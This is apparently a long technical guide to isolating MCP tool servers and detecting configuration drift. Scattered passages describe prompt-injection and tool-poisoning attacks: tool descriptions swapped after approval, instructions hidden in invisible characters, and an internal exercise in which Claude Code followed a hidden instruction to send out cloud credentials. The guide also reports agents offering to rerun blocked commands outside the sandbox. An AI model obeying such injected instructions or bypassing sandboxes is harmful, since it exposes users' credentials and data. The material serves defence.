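| Bottlerocket, from Amazon | Machines that run containers | Read-only system files, which the kernel checks against known hashes; no shell by default | Writes a complete new system to a spare partition and restarts; can return to the old one |
| Talos Linux, from Sidero Labs | Kubernetes clusters | Read-only system files; no shell or SSH, only a management interface | Installs a complete new system and keeps the previous one |
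| NixOS | General use, including laptops | Builds the system from configuration files and keeps packages in a read-only store | Creates a new generation of the system for each change; older ones stay in the boot menu |

NixOS is the only realistic choice of the three for the example developer's laptop. It can set Docker's options in the same reviewed files as everything else, but it is less strict than the other two. The home folder and much of the system's working data stay writable, and an administrator can still change things by hand.

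All three systems keep some settings outside the fixed files. For example, anyone with administrator credentials for Talos can change the machine's configuration through its management interface. Checking system files against hashes also misses some changes, because the kernel checks data when it reads it from the disk. Copy Fail, the 2026 kernel flaw, let attackers alter files only in memory, after this check. A restart would undo the alteration, but fixing the flaw requires a new kernel.

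### What stays outside the image

Access to the developer's data depends largely on things that are not in the image.

| Change | New image digest? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the server's code or a library and rebuilds the image | Yes |
| The developer adds `--privileged` to the start command | No |
| The developer mounts the whole home folder | No |
| A colleague saves a password in the project folder | No |
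| Someone gives the token more permissions at the tracker | No |
| The tracker changes who can read project 42 | No |
| The host's kernel misses an update | No |

The run-time settings are the easiest of these to control. *Immutable Server* accepts that some settings have to come from outside the image, and recommends keeping them few and testing changes to them. For the example server, the start command and the proxy's rules belong in the same repository as the code and should go through the same review. A colleague could still run a different command by hand, but it could then be compared with the approved one.

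Permissions at the tracker and in cloud accounts need separate checks, because the company that runs the service can change them without touching the container. The project folder has to keep changing, since the server's job is to read the developer's current work.

Immutable deployment also reproduces a malicious build exactly. If the developer had built an image with version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, which copied every email to the package's author, each new container would have done the same. The digest would have matched, and the developer's signature would have been genuine. Immutable deployment helps afterwards, because a company that records which digests it ran, and when, can find every affected server and the dates each one leaked email.

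### Stale images and the PHP emergency of October 2026

Restarting the example server from the same image digest removes drift, but it also brings back every flaw in that image's version of Node.js and its libraries. Removing those flaws requires a new image. People easily confuse restarting from the same image with creating a new one because they call both "rebuilding".

An emergency in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, shows how much speed matters here. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. These flaws wouldn't have affected the example server, which runs on Node.js and accepts no web requests, but its developer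 would have to take the same steps for a flaw in Node.js.

According to A'râbi's timeline, PHP published the corrected source code at 13:48 UTC, and the new official images followed between 15:48 and 16:05. But most people run applications whose images contain their own copy of PHP, and each publisher has to rebuild its own images. *PHP2Shell and Docker* (Kubisz, 2026) found that these images differed widely in age. The image for Organizr, a dashboard, dated from December 2023, and the most downloaded image for Cacti, a network monitor with no official image, dated from May 2021.

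LinuxServer.io, a group that publishes images of popular applications, had updated all its supported images by the next day, but it warned in *PHP CVE-2026-109618/109619* (2026) that older versions would not get the fix. Users who had pinned an older version to avoid unexpected changes had to choose a new one themselves. Pinning an image by digest has the same drawback, since it blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates.

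InfoQ describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all and whether the fix had arrived. A list of components should answer both questions, but it omits anything the scanner misses. Libman (2026), in *Finding PHP2Shell in Kubernetes, Including the PHP Trivy Can't See*, scanned an official WordPress image with Trivy, a widely used tool. Trivy found 1,259 vulnerabilities but none in PHP, although the image contained the vulnerable version 8.2.25. Trivy looks for PHP in the operating system's package records, and the official images compile PHP from source, which leaves no record there. Libman's company sells software that detects these copies. Syft, a free scanner, also finds them, because it reads the version from the program file. Querying the PHP version in the running container, as A'râbi recommends, is a good second check, though some Linux distributions fix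 flaws without changing the version number.

Images rebuilt in October for the PHP patches needed rebuilding again. Two days after those patches, details of another PHP flaw that lets attackers run code became public. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that PHP was preparing the update for it on November 19.

The damage may have been smaller than people feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks but no mass attacks, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Slow rebuilding is still risky, because operators couldn't have known on October 21 how many attacks would follow.

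Supporters of immutable deployment reply that manual processes cause stale images, and that automation solves the problem. A program can watch for new base images, rebuild the server, run its tests and propose the new digest. This can be fast, since the official PHP images took only two hours to get a fix. A company that rebuilds its images once a month would wait about two weeks on average. Vendors now sell this work as a service. Kaduk and Iyengar (2026), in *Java4Shell and the NGINX HTTP/2 Patched with DHI*, announce that Docker has published fixed versions of its paid and free hardened images for two flaws from November 2026.

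The reply holds for images with an active publisher and good tests. Automation can't help before a fix exists, and the first attack Amazon saw came four days before any rebuild could have helped. Automation also does little for abandoned software. PHP 8.1 and older versions got source patches but no official release, so an image based on the official `php:8.1` image stays vulnerable no matter how often someone rebuilds it.

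Fast automatic updates also let malicious releases in more easily. The vulnerability database OSV listed the bad version of postmark-mcp nine days after its publication, so a developer who waited ten days before adopting any new version would have avoided it. But the same wait would have left a PHP server exposed for ten days after the fix was released. A sensible compromise for the example server is to delay ordinary library updates for a week or two, but apply a fix for a known serious flaw as soon as it passes the tests and someone has read the change.

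## Finding and reversing drift in running systems

Rebuilding a server removes most drift, but new drift can appear an hour later and stay until the next rebuild. Between rebuilds, a program can keep comparing the running server with its declared state (the approved settings in version control) and restore whatever differs. This is called reconciliation.

### The reconciliation loop

```
every T minutes, and whenever the platform reports a change:
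    declared = the approved settings
    actual   = the settings of the running server
    for each difference between declared and actual:
        if automatic repair is on for this setting:
            restore the declared value and log the repair
        otherwise:
            report the difference to a person
```

Argo CD and Flux run this loop for Kubernetes clusters and take the declared state from a Git repository. Suppose a company hosts the ticket server in such a cluster, and someone edits the live settings to give it access to another folder.

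Argo CD rechecks an application every time one of its resources changes, according to Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization*, so it would usually find the edit within seconds. By default it only marks the application as out of sync. An operator has to turn on self-healing, which tries to restore the declared settings after five seconds, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*. The often-quoted three-minute interval is how often Argo CD checks Git for new commits. For version 3.2.1, Argo CD gives this as 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60.

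At a set interval, Flux uses a Kubernetes dry run to calculate what would change if it applied the files from Git, then corrects the differences. Flux's *Kustomization* uses a ten-minute interval in its example and recommends at least 60 seconds.

HashiCorp's Terraform does the same job for cloud resources such as virtual machines and firewalls, but normally only when someone runs it. It reads the current settings from the cloud provider, then prints a plan of the changes that would restore the declared ones. In an example from HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, someone has changed a machine's label from v1 to v2 by hand, and the plan would change it back. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* recommends a refresh-only plan for finding drift without preparing any repairs.

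### Changes that these tools miss

| Tool | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Argo CD | The Kubernetes objects of its applications | Objects outside its applications, some added settings, ignored fields |
| Flux | The Kubernetes objects it applied from Git | Packages with drift detection turned off, ignored fields, everything while an operator has paused it |
| Terraform | The cloud resources it manages | Resources created by other means, software inside a virtual machine, ignored settings |

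Several of these gaps concern additions, so a surplus permission could go undetected. Red Hat's *OpenShift GitOps not showing diff or out of sync* describes a case where someone added an environment variable to a live server. The file in Git declared no variables, and Argo CD reported no difference. The likely reason is its default method, which, according to Argo CD's *Diff Strategies*, compares the live state, the desired state and the configuration it last applied. A setting that appears only in the live state could belong to another program, so this method can ignore it.

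Terraform has a similar problem with whole resources. If someone creates a firewall rule as a separate object, the plan won't show it because Terraform doesn't manage it. Argo CD also doesn't delete objects by default when somebody removes them from Git, so a company could delete the ticket server from its repository and still have it running. Argo CD's *Orphaned Resources Monitoring* describes an optional warning for objects that belong to no application.

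Operators create other gaps by telling the tools to ignore certain fields. There are good reasons to do this, but it can make the tools' output misleading. In HashiCorp's example, Terraform ignores the machine's image and reports "No changes. Infrastructure is up-to-date" although the declared image has changed. For software packaged with Helm, a common Kubernetes format, Flux makes drift detection optional for each release. *Drift Detection* describes how Big Bang, a US military software platform, turns it on for all packages by default but allows it to be turned off for individual ones.

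None of the three normally looks at files inside a running container.

### What to compare for a tool server

| Item | Where to read the actual value | What a match doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Image digest | The container software | That the code is harmless, or that it downloads nothing later |
| Start flags | The container software | That the runtime enforces them correctly |
| Mounts | The container software | That nobody has saved a password in a mounted folder |
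| Outbound rules | The proxy's configuration, plus a test request to a forbidden address | That permitted services don't forward data |
| Token permissions | The service that issued the token | That no older token is still valid |
| Hash of tool names, descriptions and schemas | The server's own tool list | That the tools do what they did before |

The test request matters because a system can behave differently from what its settings specify. When Docker Sandboxes stopped blocking ICMP traffic after a restart, comparing the sandbox's settings would not have revealed the problem.

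The comparison also requires a complete list of servers. The NSA advises organisations to keep an inventory of their MCP tools with versions and patch history, to scan the network for unapproved servers, and to compare successive scans, since servers may change ports. Progress' *Configuration drift control*, the instructions for one vendor's MCP server, calls for keeping the server's configuration file in version control and prohibits manual edits on production machines.

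### A writable mount in the example server

Suppose the developer wants the example server to write a debugging log into the project folder. They delete the word `readonly` from the start command, find the fault and forget to put the word back. That night a script reads the running container's settings with `docker inspect` and compares them with the approved ones:

| Setting | Approved | Running | Result |
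|---|---|---|---|
| Image digest | Version 1.4 | Version 1.4 | Same |
| User | `1000:1000` | `1000:1000` | Same |
| Privileged | `false` | `false` | Same |
| Project folder, `RW` | `false` | `true` | **Different** |
| Other host folders | None | None | Same |
| Network | `tracker-only` | `tracker-only` | Same |
| Tool definitions | Approved hash | Approved hash | Same |

Version 1.4 has one extra permission, which lets it write to the project folder. A hijacked server could use this permission to plant an editor setting that runs a command on the laptop.

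Docker can't change the mounts of an existing container, so the script has to stop the server. It also has to restore `readonly` in the host application's configuration file, or the next launch will create the same writable mount. The developer should then look for files that the server changed while the mount was writable, since the repair doesn't undo those changes. `git status` lists most of these files, but it leaves out ignored files and the `.git` folder, which contains hooks and settings that can start programs.

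On a laptop, a nightly script may find no container to inspect, because the start command's `--rm` option deletes the container when the host application closes. Either checking the configuration file as well or running the comparison shortly after every launch solves this.

### Comparing tool definitions

To detect changes in a server's tools, the client requests the tool list, sorts it, writes it in a fixed format and calculates a hash. Sorting prevents false alarms when the server returns the same tools in a different order. The client should also keep the full text, because comparing hashes shows only that something changed, not what changed.

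*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that clients must store this hash at approval and ask the user again when it changes. The hash changes even when the added instructions are hidden in invisible characters, which a person reading the approval dialog would miss. The client has to check the hash every time it fetches the list. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

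Current products do little to detect drift in tool definitions. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that prompts for new approval when a tool starts to accept more kinds of input, though they couldn't determine this for two. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that stores hashes to detect changed descriptions. According to Ameur and colleagues, the scanner checked only the description, so it would have missed a new argument.

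A new argument can make an existing rule ineffective. Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an argument called `shell` in version 0.1.35. All old calls still worked, but the model could now choose which program interprets the command, so a rule written for one interpreter no longer limited what could run.

However, tool definitions often change for legitimate reasons. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the latest versions of its servers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Ameur and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that requires approval less often. Their rule accepts a change without approval only if the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments, allows no new values or fields that could affect what the tool acts on. The strictest form of the rule assumes that every argument could affect this.

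They applied several rules to 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 server packages:

| When the client asks for new approval | Requests |
|---|---|
| The description or schema has changed | 2,004 |
| The schema has changed | 1,197 |
| The schema allows something new (SchemaCaps, strictest form) | 645 |
| Old calls would no longer work | 617 |

All four rules also produce requests for the 907 entirely new tools. For the third-party servers, the first rule produced 1,895 requests over 228 updates, more than eight per update, and few people would read them all carefully. The last rule produces about as many requests as SchemaCaps, but for the wrong changes. It would have silently accepted 412 changes that allowed something new. The researchers judged that at least 76 of these affected an argument that matters for security, such as a destination address. Most of the changes flagged by a simple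 search for suspicious argument names came from two packages, so the figures don't give a rate for servers in general.

Ameur and colleagues also tested their rule on 600 artificial changes. The version submitted for peer review accepted 27 of the 330 harmful changes without prompting for confirmation. After a correction, it accepted none of them, but it still prompted for confirmation on 123 of the 270 harmless ones. For the example server, which has two tools and few updates, prompting on every change is simpler and not much of a burden.

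Rules of this kind don't help if `post_ticket` keeps its definition but starts sending copies of tickets elsewhere. *ProbeID* (2026) looks for such changes by sending each tool test requests and comparing the answers with earlier ones. After 24 hours, 4 of 59 tools had changed, but 3 belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change. Reinstalling some servers at the same versions altered 3 more tools. These tests can't detect a hidden copy if the visible answer stays the same, and running them repeatedly on `post_ticket` would fill the tracker with tickets.

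Companies with many servers miss changes if they recheck only the ones that have changed most often in the past, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*. The paper recommends tying each approval to the exact contents approved and checking all servers.

A remote server can also show different tool lists to different clients. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a signed public log where operators would submit every version of their tool schemas. A client could then compare the schemas it received with those in the log.

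### Detecting programs that were not in the image

Falco, an open-source tool that monitors system calls, has a rule for detecting new programs that an attacker has copied into a running container. Comparing settings won't reveal these programs. Docker commonly uses overlayfs, a Linux feature that stacks the image's read-only layers and puts one writable layer on top. Anything added to the container's own files goes into the top layer, so Falco raises an alert when a program starts from there. The rule works only with overlayfs.

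It misses a good deal of what an attacker could do in the example server:

- The attacker writes a script to `/tmp` and runs it with Node.js. The program that starts is Node.js, which came with the image.
- The attacker sends JavaScript that the running server evaluates in memory. No new program starts. Falco has a separate rule for programs launched from memory, but that rule wouldn't detect this either.
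- The attacker puts the malicious code in version 1.5 itself, so it is part of the image from the beginning.

Programs in mounted folders and in `/tmp` are also outside the overlay's top layer. The example's start command makes the container's own files read-only, so the rule would have almost nothing to detect there. The rule is more useful for servers that need a writable file system.

According to Falco's documentation, a common source of false alarms is administrators installing a tool in a live container to find a fault. Operators can exempt images that regularly run added programs, but then an attacker's program in such a container triggers no alert either. Aqua Security's *Dropped executable* describes a rule that triggers when someone writes a program file, before the program runs. This warns operators earlier, but also alerts them to programs that nobody ever starts.

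*Container Drift Detection with Falco* (Douglas, 2024) cites a report by Sysdig, a security company that sells drift detection and blocking software. The report found that about 25% of Kubernetes users received drift alerts and about 4% of teams blocked unexpected programs automatically. These figures measure how many people use such software, but not what share of the alerts were real attacks or how many attacks caused no alert. The low use of blocking is understandable, since Douglas warns that automatic termination can cause frequent interruptions if people regularly modify running containers.

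### How long a surplus permission lasts

Suppose a check runs every T hours and a change is equally likely at any moment between two checks. A change that happens t hours after one check waits T − t hours for the next. The average over all possible moments is

```
mean wait = (1/T) × ∫ (T − t) dt, from 0 to T  =  T/2
```

The mean exposure is T/2 plus the repair time. HashiCorp gives 24 hours as an example interval for its hosted drift checks, and Flux's example uses ten minutes. The last column of the table shows the probability that a check falls within five seconds after the change, which is 5 seconds divided by T.

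| Time between checks | Mean wait | Longest wait | Chance of a check in the first 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 0.006% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.8% |
| 3 minutes | 90 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.8% |

A program can read an SSH key of a few kilobytes and send it over an ordinary connection in less than a second, so five seconds is a generous estimate for stealing a secret. If a malicious server is already running and keeps trying to open the key, it will succeed almost as soon as someone mounts the home folder with outbound access open. Even the three-minute check would come too late more than 97% of the time. Argo CD's faster response would probably also be too slow, because it waits five seconds before starting the repair.

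Removing a surplus permission doesn't secure a credential it has already exposed. The developer should replace that credential, even without evidence of theft.

An attacker who knows when drift checks run can change a setting just after one check and reverse it before the next, so comparing settings at each check won't reveal the change. A log of changes would reveal it, if the attacker can't edit the log.

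Frequent checks work much better against accidental drift, which may go unnoticed for weeks before an attacker finds it. In the illustration with 40 servers, 0.8 surplus permissions appeared each week. If a daily check found every one and the repair was immediate, each would last half a day on average, so about 0.06 would be in effect at a typical moment, compared with nearly 2 with monthly rebuilding alone.

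### Control of the declared state

With Argo CD, deploying a change takes only a commit to the Git repository, and the build system needs no access to Argo CD itself. This removes one powerful credential but makes write access to the repository just as powerful. If an attacker adds `privileged: true` to a file that all the company's tool servers share, automatic syncing could apply it to every server within minutes. Self-healing then undoes any correction an administrator makes on the live system and restores the attacker's version.

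The repository therefore needs at least as much protection as the servers. A second person should have to approve every change, and an admission check in the cluster should refuse privileged containers whatever the repository contains. Nobody who can edit the servers' settings should also be able to change that check.

The loop also needs its own permissions. The script in the writable mount example reads settings through the Docker socket, which gives it control of the whole machine on a standard Linux installation. To reduce the risk, a very small program can query Docker and pass the results to a separate program that compares them without access to the socket. In Kubernetes, a monitor that only reports differences can run with read-only permissions. Flux can make repairs through a service account with limited permissions instead of its own account. A monitor should never run inside the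 container it checks, because a hijacked server could interfere with it there.

### When automatic repair does harm

Suppose attackers have taken over the remote ticket server, and an administrator stops it by setting the number of running copies to zero. If the configuration in Git still specifies two copies, Flux restarts the server within ten minutes, and Argo CD with self-healing restarts it within seconds. Argo CD also refuses to roll an application back to an earlier version while automated syncing is on. The administrator therefore has to change the number in Git or pause automated syncing first, and should practise this before an emergency.

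Repairs can also conflict with other automatic systems. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a small cluster where the configuration in Git specified many more copies of a program than an automatic scaling system's target. Flux raised the number at every interval, which made the cluster add a machine. The scaling system then lowered the number, and the cluster removed the machine. The cycle repeated until it became a serious incident.

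Flux now lets operators exclude individual fields, such as the number of copies, from drift correction while it keeps correcting the rest. This is much safer than turning correction off for the whole program, which used to be one of the few options. But an excluded field no longer counts as drift, so operators should never exclude mounts, security settings or network rules. For those, a sensible policy is to restore the declared value automatically when a change adds access, and to alert a person when a change removes access, since the removal may be an emergency fix.

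### Emergency access that expires by itself

Prohibiting all emergency changes isn't realistic, because people will make them anyway during an outage. A better approach is to give each one an end time. The developer who needed a writable project folder could have recorded an exception:

```
server    ticket-server
change    project folder writable
reason    debugging log
approved  14:05, by a second developer
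ends      15:05
```

The loop then needs one different line:

```
declared = the approved settings + exceptions whose end time has not passed
```

The loop treats the writable mount as approved until 15:05 and leaves it alone. At the next check after that, it stops the container and restores the read-only mount, so nobody has to remember to undo the change. If the loop is working, the writable mount lasts at most one hour plus the wait for the next check and the time the repair takes.

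Credentials can expire more reliably, because the service that accepts them can enforce the end time. If an administrator gets a one-hour tracker token, the tracker rejects it after that hour even if the loop has failed. However, an administrator with one hour of full access can create a second token that never expires, or add a permanent user. Someone should review the log after each emergency and compare accounts and permissions with those from before the emergency.

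The pause setting in Flux has no end time, so drift correction stays off until somebody sets the field back. If the operator forgets, the pause itself becomes a form of drift. A scheduled task that resumes correction after an hour would fix this, and an alert for anything still paused is a useful backup.

An outage may outlast the administrator's temporary access, so the administrator should be able to request another hour with a new reason. The system that grants it must not depend on systems likely to be down. Some companies keep a sealed emergency password for that case, and they have to change it after every use because it doesn't expire by itself.

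## What isolation costs developers, and how to choose a runtime

Developers also loosen sandboxes when there is no emergency, because a tool server that worked under `npx` fails in a container. The usual causes are missing files, missing programs and error messages that don't show what the sandbox blocked. Speed is rarely the reason, since AgentBound's container added less than half a second to startup.

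### Common problems and their remedies

| Problem | Tempting exception | Narrower remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File paths differ inside the container | Mount the home folder at its usual path | Mount only the project at its usual path |
| A program such as Git is missing | Run the server outside the container | Add the program to the image |
| A cloud or Git login is missing | Mount the home folder | Give the server its own narrow token, or use a broker |
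| The server can't reach a test database on the laptop | Share the host's whole network | Put both on a private Docker network |
| A browser won't start | Add `SYS_ADMIN` | Use a system call filter that permits what the browser needs |
| Every code change requires a new image | Run the server from a writable source folder everywhere | Mount the source code read-only, in development only |
| The image has no shell for debugging | Add a shell to the production image | Attach a temporary container with debugging tools |
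| Shared folders are slow on macOS or Windows | Turn the sandbox off | Keep a copy of the project in Docker's own storage |

The example's start command mounts the project at `/project`, but the host application uses the path `/home/dev/project`. The model may therefore call a tool with `/home/dev/project/test.log` and get an error. Changing `dst=/project` to `dst=/home/dev/project` fixes this without exposing any more files. A Windows path such as `C:\work\project` can't exist in a Linux container, so on a Windows host the server or a wrapper script has to translate paths.

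A server that controls a browser can run one inside the container, without a window. That browser has none of the developer's logins, which makes it inconvenient to test a site behind a login page, though a test account usually solves this. It is also much safer, because a server that controls the developer's everyday browser can act in every account open there.

The sandbox in Chromium, the browser engine behind Chrome, needs to create new namespaces, which Docker's default filter blocks. Coding agents with built-in sandboxes have similar trouble. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that such a sandbox may silently fall back to weaker protection when the container lacks features the sandbox needs.

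Phones are harder to isolate. A container can control an Android phone through the debugging service on the laptop, but that service accepts commands for every attached phone. An emulated phone with no personal accounts is a safer target.

To debug a container without a shell, the developer can start a second container that shares the first one's processes and network:

```
docker run --rm -it \
  --pid container:<server> --network container:<server> \
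  <image with debugging tools>
```

Developers can diagnose message problems with MCP Inspector, a test program for tool servers that shows what the client and server exchange. It needs to be kept up to date because, according to the NSA, versions before 0.14.1 let attackers run code through crafted messages.

Live reloading needs a program that watches the mounted source folder and restarts the server after each edit. On macOS and Windows, change notifications don't always reach the container, so the program may have to check the files at short intervals instead.

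File sharing can also cause commands to hang. In *Sandboxed shell commands intermittently hang indefinitely*, a Cursor user reports that about one in three sandboxed commands never finished, including `echo`. Cursor's team explained that its sandbox scans the project before each command, and that the scan can stall on folders shared through Docker Desktop. Their first suggestion was to disable the sandbox, and their second was to clone the project into the container's own storage, which avoids the shared folder and keeps the sandbox's protection.

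### From inconvenience to exception

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, a poorly fitting sandbox was one of the causes. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. The agent's software then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off entirely. The 41 reports don't show how often users give up on sandboxing, because they also include sandboxes that were too permissive, and because people publish reports mainly when something goes wrong.

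Zhong and colleagues compared six coding tools. Only Codex and Cursor turned on a sandbox by default, and both allowed this kind of fallback. Three others left it to the user to turn one on, and one had no sandbox. Defaults are changing, and the editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web requests by default.

Product designers also make exceptions to isolation. Anthropic's Claude Cowork originally ran local tool servers inside its virtual machine, but the company moved them out. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, their dependencies broke when it updated, and some needed local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. These reasons are understandable, but a malicious local server can now have all the user's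 rights, even though the agent's code runs in a virtual machine.

Mounting the home folder is probably the most dangerous of the common exceptions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden instruction to read the cloud credentials in the home folder and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have worked, because the instruction came from the user and looked routine. Mounting the home folder in the example server's container would remove the limit on file access.

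Better error messages prevent some exceptions. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that Cursor's agents at first kept retrying blocked commands, but recovered far better once the error message named the restriction responsible. The example server's proxy should likewise return "blocked: only ticket creation is allowed", because a developer who sees only a timeout may suspect that the whole sandbox is at fault.

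### Separate profiles for development and production

Someone who is writing a tool server needs more freedom than someone who uses it. If both use the same settings, the developer's conveniences end up in everyday use. Two complete profiles, kept in version control, prevent this:

| | Development profile | Production profile |
|---|---|---|
| Server code | Source folder, with live reloading | Image named by digest |
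| Files | A sample project | The real project, read-only |
| Token | Creates tickets in a test project | Creates tickets in project 42 |
| Network | `tracker-test`, which also allows package downloads | `tracker-only` |
| Debugging | Shell and detailed logs | No shell, short logs |

"Production" here means real work with real data, even on a laptop. The development profile is permissive, but it gives the server nothing valuable to steal. Each network has its own proxy, and only the proxy on `tracker-only` holds the real token. If someone copies the development profile into daily use, tickets go to the test project, so the mistake soon becomes obvious.

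The production profile shouldn't inherit settings from the development one, or a convenience added for debugging could pass into production. With two separate files, a reviewer would see a change like this:

```
- mount: /home/dev/project   access: read
+ mount: /home/dev           access: write
```

Developers also need to remove unnecessary permissions from profiles. *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a coding agent needs the permissions that a project's rules request. It runs a task in a sandbox with all of those permissions, then again in sandboxes that each lack one, and compares the results. A developer could do the same with the ticket server's test suite. If the tests miss a rarely used function, a permission that only that function needs may look unnecessary. If two permissions can substitute for each other, each will look unnecessary when removed alone, so the developer also needs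 to test the final profile as a whole.

Ordinary users may not write good profiles. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the users wrote themselves stopped fewer overreaching actions than either approving each action or letting a model decide. A company should therefore supply tested profiles and have a second person review changes to them.

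### Fewer permission prompts

Isolation can also save effort, because an agent that can do little damage needs to ask permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. The sandbox covered shell commands, which could run without a prompt if they stayed within permitted folders and network addresses.

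Anthropic doesn't say how many users this comparison covered, over what period, or what method it used. The figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show how much time people saved or how many attacks the sandbox stopped. It also comes from the agent's shell, not from tool servers.

Cursor reports a smaller effect. According to Betts and colleagues, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. The 40% isn't directly comparable with the other company's figure because Cursor counts every stop. Cursor also doesn't describe its sample, and both companies are measuring their own product.

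An academic test also supports this. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the agent doesn't have to ask before each write. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary setup and matched its 99% success rate. These researchers were also testing their own system, which restricts only files.

The lost prompts probably provided little protection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. If that rate and the 84% reduction applied to the same 100 prompts, users would have refused only 7, so they would have approved at least 77 of the 84 that disappeared. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval in a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

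For the example server, the developer can safely let `read_file` run without an approval prompt, since the process can read only one project. If outsiders can read the tickets, `post_ticket` should still require approval. The prompt would then appear only when data is about to be sent out, which gives the developer a better reason to read it.

### Laptops or central infrastructure

A company can run tool servers on each developer's laptop or on central machines that everyone connects to.

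| | Laptop | Central infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | No network trip to the server | A network trip, and possibly a wait for a sandbox to start |
| Privacy | Files stay on the laptop unless the server or model provider receives them | The operator can see what the server processes |
| Patching | Every laptop needs the new version | One update covers everyone |
| Credentials | Spread over many laptops | Off the laptops, but concentrated in one place |
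| Control | The developer can inspect and stop the server | The company can enforce profiles and keep complete logs |

Stacklok's *The Enterprise IT Security Guide to Claude and MCP* argues for central hosting, which Stacklok sells. It estimates that in a company of 10,000 people, 15.28% of employees run an average of two tool servers each, or about 3,000 installations, most of them without a security review. On a central platform, each user signs in with a company account, and the servers' credentials stay in a central store. When someone leaves, the company disables one account instead of replacing a key shared by the whole team.

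Running a tool server on the developer's laptop has some advantages over running it centrally. The example server reads a test log that may exist only on the developer's machine, and a central server couldn't read it unless it was uploaded. The developer can also keep a local server at a fixed version. Anthropic notes that a remote server can change its behaviour at any time after approval, though this matters less if the company runs the remote server itself.

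Network latency rarely determines the choice of runtime, because a round trip to a nearby data centre is short compared with the time a model takes to respond. Starting a separate sandbox for every session is a bigger problem. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, mentions sudden bursts of demand and the cost of idle machines.

Central hosting also makes each failure larger. A stolen laptop usually exposes one developer's tokens, but the leaked Smithery credential gave control of more than 3,000 hosted apps. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) cites a flaw in how the work-management service Asana separated its customers, which affected up to 1,000 companies in May 2025.

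Local servers can be exposed to other people too. Stacklok describes hundreds of servers that accepted connections from any device on the same network, so a stranger on the office Wi-Fi could call their tools. The example server avoids this because it uses stdio.

Strong isolation on a laptop can also hide activity from the company. According to Anthropic, security software on the host can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but that is slower than live monitoring.

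A company can combine central and local hosting. It can publish approved images and profiles centrally and run them on laptops, which standardises versions without moving private files. It could also split the example server in two, with `read_file` on the laptop without network access and `post_ticket` on a central machine with the token, so that neither half could leak the project alone. The model could still copy text from one to the other, and Errico and colleagues warn that an agent connected to several servers can bridge their networks.

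### What the official guidance recommends

The NSA, the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published guidance in 2026. The coalition's is the most specific about isolation. It recommends sandboxing every server that uses its host's files, commands or network, or that runs code written by a model. It adds that containers are not a strong security boundary and suggests gVisor or Kata Containers for better isolation.

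| | NSA, May | CIS, April | Coalition for Secure AI, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Confine each tool with operating system features and deny access it doesn't need | Absent from the published summary | Always sandbox servers that touch the host; consider more than a container |
| Network | A proxy that allows only certain addresses and methods | Restrict the addresses a server listens on, and encrypt traffic | Use stdio for local servers |
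| Location | Local for private data | No stated preference in the summary | Local for development and personal use |
| Changes | Keep an inventory, patch, scan the network | Approved lists, signed software, new capabilities denied by default | Signed and pinned software, inventory, staged updates |

CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) adapts its general security controls to tool servers. The guide's summary, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, focuses on authorization. The server or a gateway must check whether a call is allowed, and a request from the model never counts as permission. These checks address misuse of legitimate tools, which a sandbox can't detect, but a gateway checks only messages, so it can't replace process isolation.

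The NSA names AppContainer, seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux as ways to isolate tools. They aren't interchangeable, since seccomp alone wouldn't protect the SSH keys.

The sources disagree most clearly about where to run the server. The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce leakage, while the Coalition for Secure AI warns that a laptop's protection may be too weak for production work with sensitive data. Running the server on the company's own machines, close to the data, would address both concerns.

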